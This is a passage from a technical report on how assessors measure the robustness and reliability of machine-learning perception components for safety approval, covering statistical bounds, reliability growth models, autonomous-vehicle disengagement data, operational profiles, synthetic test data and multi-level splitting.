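ISO's example of such a method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. Lily Weng and colleagues published an influential version in 2018. For an input x₀, let g(x) be the network's score for the class it chose minus its score for another class. The decision changes when g falls to zero. If g cannot change by more than L per unit of distance anywhere within a radius R of x₀, then a perturbation that changes the decision must be at least as large as

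min(g(x₀) / L, R).

L is called the local Lipschitz constant. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large network, so the assessor estimates it:

1. Pick many random points within the radius R, in batches, and calculate how steeply g changes at each point.
2. Keep the steepest value from each batch.
3. Fit a distribution for maxima that has a finite upper end, the reverse Weibull, to these values.
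4. Use the upper end of the distribution as the estimate of L.

The assessor repeats this for each alternative class and keeps the smallest bound.

Suppose the network scores an image 4.0 for No Entry and 1.5 for the nearest alternative, so g is 2.5. The steepest slope in each batch ranges from 4.1 to 4.7, and the fitted distribution ends at 5.0. The estimated bound is 2.5 / 5.0 = 0.5, so perturbations smaller than 0.5 should not change the decision. Using the steepest sampled slope would give 0.53, which is probably too high because random points are unlikely to include the steepest point.

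The result is an estimate of a lower bound, not a guarantee. If the sample missed a narrow region where g changes at 10 per unit, L supports a bound of only 0.25. The estimate is especially misleading for a network whose scores are flat almost everywhere and jump at a few places, because nearly every sampled slope is close to zero, which makes the estimated bound far too large.

ISO doesn't explain in detail why assessors should use the method only for comparison. One likely reason is that the bound is a distance between lists of pixel values, which has no fixed relation to an amount of fog or glare. That makes it hard to say whether 0.5 is enough, but if a second network has an average bound of 0.31 on the same images, using the same distance measure, the first network appears more robust. Dong and colleagues warn that even these averages can mislead, because they combine worst cases from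 many inputs without showing how common failures are around each input.

Curvature metrics rely on the manifold assumption, the idea that real data fill only a small, smooth part of the space of possible inputs. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, while photographs of signs form something closer to a curved surface within that space. The network maps this surface to another surface in its outputs. ISO reasons that changes in the input have less effect when the output surface is simpler and less curved.

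The draft refers to a published method and gives no formula, but a simplified case with one changing condition illustrates the idea. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be a network's scores for the correct class at three evenly spaced levels of brightness. A rough measure of bending is

|s₁ − 2s₂ + s₃|.

A network with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 has a curvature of 0. One with scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.86 has a curvature of 0.36, because its score dips in the middle. On this measure, the first network is more robust. But a network with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a curvature of 0 too, even though the change in brightness reverses its decision. Low curvature shows that a network responds evenly, but the response can still be steep. This seems a good reason not to use curvature as a pass/fail criterion.

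### Failures over time

None of the five families measures how long a system will run before it fails. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about failure-free operation needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and a record of exposure, such as miles, hours of work or calls to a software tool. Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the amount of exposure.

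ISO/IEC TS 25570 is to supply methods for this. In its project proposal, ISO plans to build on existing software measures such as failure rate and mean time between failures. The project's *Outline for Form 4* lists the statistical models it will cover, including the non-homogeneous Poisson process and the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull models. Engineers have long used these models to track software's reliability as developers repair it.

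A Poisson process describes events that happen independently of one another at a certain rate. At a constant rate, the chance of no failure is e^(−λt), as in the banking example. In a non-homogeneous Poisson process, the rate changes over time, for example because developers keep fixing faults. Let Λ(t) be the expected number of failures by time t. The chance of no failure between times t₁ and t₂ is then

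e^(−[Λ(t₂) − Λ(t₁)]).

The three named models are different formulas for Λ(t), each with constants θ that analysts fit to the data.

| Model | Λ(t) | How the failures develop |
|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ₁) · ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t) | The rate starts at θ₂ and falls steadily, but the total has no upper limit |
| Gompertz | θ₁ · θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₁θ₃ | The rate can rise before it falls, and the total approaches θ₁(1 − θ₃) |
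| Weibull | θ₁ · [1 − e^(−θ₂ · t^θ₃)] | The rate can rise before it falls if θ₃ is above 1, and the total approaches θ₁ |

As an example of the Musa-Okumoto model, take a fleet that drives 1,000 miles a day and starts with 0.2 failures per thousand miles. Let θ₂ be 0.2, θ₁ be 0.02 and t be the number of days. After two years, or 730 days, the expected number of failures is

Λ(730) = (1/0.02) · ln(1 + 0.02 × 0.2 × 730) = 50 · ln(3.92) ≈ 68.

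At a constant rate, there would have been 146 failures. The failure rate has fallen by a factor of 3.92, from 0.2 to about 0.05 per thousand miles. The chance of driving 10,000 miles without a failure has risen from 14 to 60 per cent.

In all three models the rate eventually approaches zero. That is plausible for a program with a limited number of coding errors that developers find and correct one by one. But a car's perception system keeps encountering new situations, so a curve that fits two years of data may underestimate the rate in the third.

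The models also describe a product under repair, whereas an applicant usually seeks approval for one version with frozen weights. That version's failure rate changes only if its hardware or conditions of use change. A falling curve is therefore evidence that the development programme is working, but the authority needs the failure rate of the version it is approving. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair and say developers must retest whatever a change affects, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid.

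The *Outline for Form 4* includes a case where time-based measurement suits an AI system well. A product relies on another company's forecasting model, accessed over the internet, and always uses the latest version. Some past updates changed the form of the output and made the product fail. The product's developers do not know when the next update will come, but they can measure how often such breaking changes have occurred, which testing the current version's accuracy would not reveal.

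The definition of failure can matter as much as the choice of model. For generative AI, Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. They also count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person. An assessor who checked only the final answers could calculate a quite different failure rate from the same records.

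### What disengagements measure

The outline illustrates these models with a study of self-driving cars, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021). California requires companies that test such cars on its public roads to report every disengagement, which occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology has failed or the test driver needs to take over for safety. The study covers four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. The last column of the table gives the model that fitted each company's data well, according to the *Outline for Form 4*.

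| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 12,100 | Gompertz |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 8,300 | Gompertz |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 4,440 | Weibull |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 1,690 | Musa-Okumoto |

Hong and colleagues multiplied the underlying rate by each car's daily mileage, so that a car would not appear less reliable just because it drove further. Because the companies reported mileage only by month, the researchers spread each month's total evenly over its days. They fitted splines, flexible curves that don't assume a particular formula, to check whether the standard models were adequate. They used another model to test whether some cars in a fleet had consistently more disengagements than others.

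The outline suggests that different models fitted because of differences in sample size, driving speed, surroundings and the events themselves. Sample size may explain much of it for the two smaller companies, because curves of different shapes can fit almost equally well with only 43 or 58 events. A standard therefore cannot prescribe one formula in advance. An assessor has to fit several and check them, ideally against data not used in the fitting.

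Hong and colleagues use the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability, partly because responsibility for a collision can be hard to determine. Most disengagements involve no collision. Some reflect the driver as much as the car, since a company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements with the same software.

The count also omits errors that neither the car nor the driver detects. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which uses the same proxy, describes disengagements as the result of detected failures. If a car fails to detect a cyclist outside its path and nobody reacts, the count does not include the error. Better fault detection could therefore raise the disengagement rate while making the car safer.

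Comparing companies is also difficult because their cars drove in different places. Zoox, which had the highest rate, tested in downtown San Francisco. The city alone can't explain this, since Cruise tested in the same city and had a fifth of Zoox's rate. The data don't show how much of the difference comes from the streets, the drivers or the software.

Disengagements may also come in clusters, as image errors do. Pan and colleagues warn that field records often vary more than a Poisson process allows, which makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. Under the Poisson assumption, the 95 per cent interval for Waymo is about 0.07 to 0.09 disengagements per thousand miles, below Cruise's 0.10 to 0.14. If the true variance were four times as large, the intervals would be twice as wide, at 0.06 to 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.16. They would then overlap, which would weaken the case for ranking one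 company above the other.

A disengagement rate is most useful in a safety assessment as a measure of how often a car needs its fallback. If a car disengages 0.083 times per thousand miles, as Waymo's did, and the driver fails to take over properly once in every 1,000 disengagements, failed takeovers occur at a rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The total rate of dangerous events also includes undetected errors, which disengagement records don't include.

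### Weighting failure rates by the operational profile

Before a system has been in use, there are no field records, so an assessor needs a way to use tests on the model to predict how often the system will fail. The outline for TS 25570 cites an early method for this by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, which Dong and colleagues later extended. The method combines the local probability of failure around an input with how often inputs of that kind occur.

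The method divides all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, the assessor estimates λᵢ, the share of inputs in the cell that the model misclassifies, and Opᵢ, the probability that an input in operation falls in that cell. The overall probability of misclassifying a random input is

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells.

This is the same quantity as Pai's failure probability, calculated cell by cell. Suppose there are three cells: clear daylight, with 70 per cent of inputs and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent; rain, with 25 per cent of inputs and a rate of 1 per cent; and low sun, with 5 per cent of inputs and a rate of 20 per cent. The overall failure probability is 0.0007 + 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0132, or 1.32 per cent. Low sun is the rarest condition but causes three quarters of the failures. An unweighted average of the three rates would be 7 per cent, more than five times too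 high.

Real cells are much smaller than a weather condition, because each must have a single correct label. Dong and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that, in several image datasets, examples of different classes are always at least a certain distance apart. They estimate this distance from the available data and make the cells smaller than it. The assessment then proceeds as follows:

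1. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by spreading a little probability around every recorded input and adding up the results, a technique called kernel density estimation.
2. Find each cell's correct label from the recorded inputs in it. If the cell is empty, use the label that the model itself gives most often to random points there.
3. Test the model on random points in each cell and count the wrong answers. If a cell contains recorded inputs with different labels, treat every answer in it as wrong.
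4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability, add the products, and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in a square, each with two classes. The first came from a challenge that the rail company Siemens Mobility set, and the assessment divided it into 62,500 cells.

| Dataset | Error on test set | Unweighted average over cells | Estimate weighted by profile |
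|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, the model makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where data points are also most common. Weighting by the profile therefore raises the estimate by almost two thirds. In the sparse dataset, points are spread more evenly, so the weighting changes little.

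The difference from the test error is harder to explain. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate also estimates the probability that the method calculates, yet on the sparse data the two differ by a factor of ten. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' robustness on these simple datasets. Another possible cause is the labelling of empty cells. The method labels an empty cell by the model's own vote, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the label is wrong too and every answer there counts as correct. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is indeed largest for the sparse dataset and smallest for the dense one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling rule is a strong assumption if such failure regions exist.

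The published confidence limits may also be wrong. For the Siemens example, the upper limit is 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent. This limit follows from the paper's formula only if the figures labelled as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit should be about 0.88 per cent.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A small black-and-white image from MNIST, a widely used dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Dividing the range of each pixel in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Almost none of them contain a recorded image or correspond to a picture that a camera could take.

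For images, Dong and colleagues therefore replace the full grid with a sample. They train a network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the operational profile from these. They test the model on small regions around randomly selected known images and calculate a weighted average of the results. On MNIST, the weighted estimate was much lower than the unweighted one because the estimated profile was very uneven. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the profile was flatter and the two estimates were closer.

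The researchers applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks. They first traced hazards, such as the vehicle coming too close to the equipment, back to the misclassifications that could cause them. They then compared a normally trained detector with one given adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. The adversarially trained detector had a lower estimated failure probability.

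A second case study, on a physical ground robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign, gave a less favourable result. Adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision on test images, which combines precision and recall, from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm overall reliability when a network loses too much accuracy in exchange for robustness. A robustness metric alone could have ranked the worse detector higher. The paper graphs the failure probabilities for both vehicles but does not tabulate them or compare them with failures in later use. The case studies therefore show that the method can run on realistic systems, but not how accurate its predictions are.

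The result for images is also less certain than its confidence limit implies, because the limit covers only the uncertainty from testing a selection of regions. Dong and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated profile and in each region's failure rate are negligible. The regions surround existing images, so the estimate leaves out any hazard that is missing from the data. Dong and colleagues expect the profile to be easier to estimate for self-driving cars, where companies have recorded millions of miles of driving, than for underwater vehicles.

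The method gives a probability per input and assumes that successive inputs are independent. For the braking aid, an applicant would still have to convert this probability into one per sign, and the runs of similar images that undermined the binomial formula would cause the same difficulty. The method covers only classification, and Dong and colleagues leave the reliability of locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them to future work.

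## Selecting by the information available

Dong and colleagues could weight failure rates by an operational profile because they had recorded data to estimate it from. Many assessors have no such data, and some also lack labels or access to the network's weights. Assessors cannot use a method that requires information they lack, however closely its metric relates to safety.

The table lists the information each family of methods needs. ISO's draft robustness standard states some of these needs, such as which methods work without labels. The others follow from how the methods work.

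| Method family | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Performance drop | Labelled data from normal and altered conditions |
| Targeted and metamorphic tests | Inputs, a model of the change, and a rule for how the output should respond |
| Probability of a violation | Inputs, a way to generate random variations, and a property to check |
| Separability | Inputs, the network's scores and, in practice, its gradients |
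| Curvature | The training data and the network's outputs |
| Gradient-based attacks | Labelled inputs, a limit on the size of the change, and the weights |
| Formal proof | The weights and structure, an exact set of inputs, and an exact property |
| Failure rate weighted by profile | Labelled data for each condition and an operational profile |
| Models of failures over time | A definition of failure, and a record of failures and exposure |

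Reading the table in the other direction shows what an assessor loses when an item is missing.

| Missing item | What drops out | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Performance drop, profile-weighted failure rate | Metamorphic tests |
| Model of the perturbation | Targeted tests, formal proof | Data collected in the altered conditions |
| Written specification of correct behaviour | Targeted tests, formal proof | Labelled examples |
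| Weights | Formal proof, gradient-based attacks, most separability estimates | Random sampling |
| Training data | Curvature | Newly collected test data |
| Operational profile | Profile-weighted failure rate | A separate limit for each condition |
| Service record | Models of failures over time | Trials and simulation |

A performance drop can be measured without two of these items because data can take the place of a definition. For example, testers can photograph 1,000 signs in fog without describing fog mathematically, and the labels show the right answers. A formal proof can't use data in place of a definition. ISO calls a detailed specification of the expected response a prerequisite for formal methods, but only some statistical methods need one.

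### Three types of dataset

The ISO draft distinguishes three types of dataset for robustness tests, and the choice depends on the method.

- **Common data:** one collection that resembles what the system will receive in use, such as 5,000 images from ordinary taxi runs. The assessor then alters the images automatically, for example by adding noise.
- **Matched pairs:** each item appears in a normal and an abnormal version that differ only in the property under test. An example is the same sign photographed from the same spot through a clean lens and a wet one.
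- **Separate normal and abnormal sets:** two collections that may differ in size and source, such as 3,000 clear images from one airport and 800 foggy images from another.

Separate sets are usually the easiest to obtain, but their results are harder to interpret. ISO requires the sets to differ mainly in the property under test. If the foggy airport also has older signs, the performance drop combines the effects of fog and age. Matched pairs avoid this problem. They also reveal changes that cancel out, because the assessor can count every answer that switches from right to wrong or the reverse.

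Assessors can select existing data, generate new data, search a collection for matching pairs, or transform data they already have. The draft requires them to document and justify whichever process they use. They often cannot rely on selection alone because, according to the National Academies, public datasets exist for very few safety-critical applications.

### Testing without labels

CheckList's typing-error test is an example of metamorphic testing, which compares outputs before and after a known change to the input and so needs no labels. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, uses the term "metamorphic relation" for the rule for how the output should respond to that change.

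For the braking aid, one relation could be that mirroring an image from left to right does not change whether it contains a No Entry sign, because the sign is symmetrical. Suppose an assessor mirrors 1,000 unlabelled images and the network changes its answer on 40 of them. At least one answer in each of those 40 pairs must be wrong, so the network makes at least 40 errors on the 2,000 images, an error rate of at least 2 per cent.

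The test gives no upper limit on the error rate, because a network can be consistently wrong. ETSI likewise warns that passing a metamorphic test does not guarantee correctness.

The relation can also be wrong. ETSI's example is that flipping a handwritten digit horizontally or vertically should not change the network's answer. That is reasonable for 0 and 8, but a mirrored 2 can look like a 5 and a mirrored 7 is not a digit, so a good network would fail this test. Artificial fog raises the same difficulty. Light fog should not change the answer, but fog thick enough to hide a sign should, so the assessor has to justify a maximum density.

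Developers of autonomous vehicles have used metamorphic testing widely. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes several examples. DeepTest changed the lighting and weather in road images to find inconsistent behaviour in driving networks, and DeepRoad used generative networks to make the weather more realistic. Another team applied metamorphic tests to simulated drones and found collisions and perception failures.

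Differential testing is another way to test without labels. The assessor runs the same input through two implementations that should agree, such as one network built in two software frameworks, and investigates any difference. This helps check that a network still behaves the same after engineers move it to an embedded processor. It cannot reveal errors that both versions share, including anything the network learned wrongly.

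### When the supplier withholds the weights or the training data

A company that buys a perception component may be unable to inspect its internals. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an assessor can submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the network's intermediate calculations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

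*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds a grey-box level, typical of a company that runs another firm's model and has the operating logs but not the weights. Those logs can be valuable for a reliability assessment because they may show how often each kind of input occurs and when the system failed.

With black-box access alone, an assessor can gather much of the evidence discussed so far by measuring performance drops, running metamorphic tests and estimating how often random noise changes an answer. The most important metric for the braking aid, the share of signs it fails to confirm, also requires only labelled recordings and the component's outputs. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider white-box techniques better for individual components and black-box techniques often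 better for whole systems.

The weights would let the assessor search for failures more efficiently. With them, software can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input increases the error fastest, in roughly the time of a few runs of the network. An assessor who sees only the scores can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time, but this takes about 150,000 runs for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the supplier provides only the final answer, this estimate usually fails, because changing one pixel slightly rarely alters the answer. A low failure rate in a black-box attack is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate in a gradient-based one.

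Formal methods would add the certainty that random sampling lacks, which matters most against deliberate attacks. It matters less for weather because, as the National Academies point out, real changes in conditions often can't be described as simple changes to an image.

Without the training data, the assessor cannot check whether test images also appeared in training, which would make the results look too good. The assessor can solve this problem by collecting new images after the supplier freezes the network. The assessor also cannot see which conditions the training data covered thinly, and this is harder to make up for because those are the conditions an assessor would most want to test. Cross-validation, which repeatedly retrains a network on different parts of its data, is also impossible, but this matters less because it evaluates the training procedure more than the finished network.

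Two recent systems use cryptography to produce formal results without revealing the weights. Both build on CROWN, an algorithm that bounds each non-linear step in a network between two straight lines and uses them to calculate how far the output can change. If the chosen class still scores highest in the worst case, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

In *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), the supplier runs this calculation and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an assessor that the result is correct but reveals nothing else about the weights. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the supplier took five minutes to create a proof and the assessor took ten seconds to check it. An earlier private system for certifying fairness, a related property, could handle only about 100 parameters. The supplier also commits to the weights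 cryptographically, so it cannot change them afterwards. The assessor still has to confirm that the committed network is the one in the product.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the supplier and the assessor calculate the result together without seeing each other's data. The supplier therefore cannot tune its network to the assessor's test images. The calculation took 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection, and gave the same results as ordinary verification. However, the method works only for fully connected networks with one common type of activation. It also assumes that both parties follow the protocol honestly, but a supplier with a contract at stake might submit a different network.

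Both systems require the supplier to disclose the network's architecture, and each result covers only small changes to one input. They show that secret weights no longer always prevent formal proof, at least for small networks, but they don't make the proofs any more relevant to fog or glare.

### New products without a record

An authority wants evidence from operation before it approves a product, but the product cannot enter normal operation without approval. To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the braking aid misses fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, its developer would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. Ten aircraft that each pass four signs a day would take more than a year to complete them. The developer could collect this record before approval by running the system without showing its alerts to the crew, but a major change to the network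 could mean starting again.

The problem is much worse for rarer events. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

The operational profile is just as hard to obtain, and a wrong one can change the result substantially. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. If 80 per cent of a user's tasks resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, the expected score is 84 per cent. It falls to 62 per cent if only 20 per cent resemble the easier test. According to the paper, a public dataset is only a proxy for the profile unless someone establishes how it relates to the intended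 use.

When a short log exists, an assessor can calculate with a range of profiles. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which avoids committing to one prior belief about usage. If m of the M logged inputs belong to a condition, the model puts the condition's expected frequency between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s is the weight given to prior belief, often 1 or 2. Take the earlier example in which a model fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs in clear daylight, 1 per cent in rain and 20 per cent in low sun. A log of 20 inputs contains 14, 5 and 1 of these. With s = 2, low sun accounts for between 4.5 and 13.6 per cent of inputs, and the overall failure probability is between 1.2 and 3.0 per cent. If a log of 2,000 inputs has the same proportions, the range narrows to 1.32 to 1.34 per cent.

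This range does not include sampling error, and it assumes that the log represents future use. If the test flights took place in summer, low winter sun would look rare in the log, no matter how many inputs the developer recorded.

An applicant does not need the profile if they can show that the component meets its failure-rate limit in every condition. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in each condition, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, whatever the weights. This is demanding because a rare condition must meet the same limit as a common one. The list of conditions must also be complete, and developers of a new product are especially likely to have missed some.

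### How far synthetic data can replace field data

Simulated or artificially altered data can fill many of these gaps, but a simulation that is easier than reality can give an assessor false confidence, and one with unrealistic features can cause false alarms.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared artificial and real data for testing networks that label every pixel in a street scene. The researchers trained many networks on the same images of normal conditions, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption and on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The table shows the correlation between the networks' scores on artificial and real data, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

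| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. For a safety assessment of one condition, the individual results matter more, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A correlation shows only whether the same networks do well on both kinds of data, so even a perfect correlation would not show that a 7-point drop in artificial fog means a 7-point drop in real fog.

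In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four systems for detecting road debris in drone images, using 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. All four had lower absolute scores on the synthetic images, with F1 falling by between 0.076 and 0.205, but their order stayed the same. The best system remained first in all 10,000 resamplings of each dataset. The errors were less consistent than the ranking, and one system's false detections rose from 1.9 per real image to 10.2 per synthetic image.

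In another test, four detectors of vehicles and pedestrians processed 1,610 real images and 446 synthetic ones. This time all the scores were higher on the synthetic images, where the detector that did best on real images came last.

| Detector | Average precision, real | Average precision, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
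| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

The real scores are close together and have no confidence intervals, so the true order is uncertain. The real and synthetic images also came from different kinds of scenes. But synthetic data lowered scores in one test and raised them in the other, so an assessor cannot apply a standard correction.

Zhi and colleagues also compared the synthetic images with real ones from the same five kinds of drone mission and found that the synthetic images had too few small objects. In three of the five, at most about 1 per cent of the synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. Small objects are generally harder to detect, so a set like this could create false confidence.

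A network may give the same output for a real image and its synthetic copy for different reasons. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 96 real driving images, each with copies from ten image generators. For three perception networks, they calculated a small change to each image that would shift the output by a set amount. The location of the change indicates which parts of the image the network relies on.

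Of the 2,880 comparisons, 426 ranked high for similarity of image and output but also for difference in the parts that mattered. The share depends on where the researchers set the cut-offs, and for two of the networks a different explanation technique ranked the generators differently. On 60 further pairs, however, agreement between outputs barely correlated with agreement between the relevant parts. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that a simulator will reproduce the network's failures in new scenes. The technique requires gradients, so an assessor without the weights cannot use it.

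Engineers can simulate part of a whole-vehicle test and run the rest for real. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four ways of running matching tests with a small indoor car: full simulation, a real car receiving simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual obstacles added to its real sensor data, and fully real driving. Differences in what the car sensed affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to fully real driving and was the only alternative that reproduced the real failures. A small indoor car differs greatly from a road vehicle, but the result agrees with *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies in which engineers said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable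 for testing perception.

An applicant who relies on simulation will often have to produce their own evidence that its results hold on the road. In the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 of 235 studies on the gap between simulated and real driving reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. There may therefore be evidence that a simulator's images are realistic, but none that a car that passes a test in simulation would also pass it on the road. To show this, the applicant has to run a sample of the same tests in simulation and on the road and compare the pass/fail results.

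## Selecting by the computing cost of verification

The number of tests an assessor needs grows as the permitted failure probability shrinks. Suppose a component fails on a share p of inputs, and the assessor tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the operational profile. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, the assessor needs enough tests that a component failing at exactly that rate would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time:

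(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests without a failure | Running time at 100 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 30 seconds |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (one missed sign) | 14,978 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 11 months |

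Producing the inputs is usually harder than running the tests, because an assessor can divide the running time among many computers. The ten aircraft in the earlier example pass 40 signs a day between them, so they would need about 200,000 years to pass three billion. A simulator could create the approaches faster, but it would have to render every image.

A good component can easily fail such a test. If the braking aid's true miss rate is one sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 14,978 approaches without a miss. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74 per cent. Allowing for one miss raises the number of approaches needed to about 23,700.

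### Testing images instead of approaches

Dividing the system's objective into requirements on its parts makes the tests much smaller. Under the 6-of-12 rule, the braking aid meets its objective if the network misses at most 12.4 per cent of images. An assessor can show this with 100 independent images if the network misses at most six of them.

The saving is even larger for stricter objectives. If the system could miss only one sign in a billion, the same rule would allow a miss rate of about 2 per cent per image. The assessor could show this with 149 images and no misses among them, instead of three billion approaches.

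That result holds only if the 12 images of one approach fail independently, which they often don't. If dirt hid the sign on one approach in a million, the system would fail at least a thousand times more often than its objective allows, but 149 images would almost certainly not include such a sign. The assessor would again need the three billion approaches to rule out such shared causes by testing alone.

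Engineers can also divide the objective between different pieces of equipment. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative hazard analysis for an autonomous aircraft. An erroneous pitch angle is catastrophic and may occur in at most 10⁻⁹ of approaches. Failing to detect the runway is only a major failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁴. Conventional safety functions bound and monitor the detector's output. This division reduces the testing needed for the learned part from three billion approaches to about 30,000. The argument again requires that conditions that make the detector fail, such as fog, do not also make the equipment that checks it fail.

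### Multi-level splitting

Plain sampling is inefficient because the model easily passes nearly every test. In multi-level splitting, a technique dating from 1951, the assessor instead moves towards the failures in stages. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted the technique to neural networks.

It requires a score s(x) that shows how close the network is to failing on an input x. For a classifier, s can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The network fails when s reaches zero, so an input with a score of −0.1 is nearer to failure than one with −4. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing levels below zero, then

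Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ the last level).

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and calculate their scores.
2. Set the first level so that the worst 10 per cent of inputs reach it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a long series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the level.
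5. Repeat with a higher level until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that survived.

If 10 per cent of inputs survive at each of the first six levels and 30 per cent at the seventh, the failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷. With 1,000 random steps per input, each level takes ten million runs of the network, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes fewer than 100 million runs. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to observe 100 failures, enough for an estimate accurate to about 10 per cent.

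Webb and colleagues compared plain sampling with multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had formally checked 500 properties of this network and found 172 false. Plain sampling used ten billion inputs per property and took about three minutes, but found no violation of eight of the false properties. Multi-level splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, multi-level splitting took five to fifteen minutes, compared with an hour for five million plain samples.

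Any violation the method finds is real and proves the property false. When it finds none, the assessor has only statistical evidence that violations are rare. The method stops once its estimate of the probability of a violation falls below a chosen minimum, so violations less likely than that may still exist. Webb and colleagues therefore consider the method less suitable where an adversary will search for the worst input.

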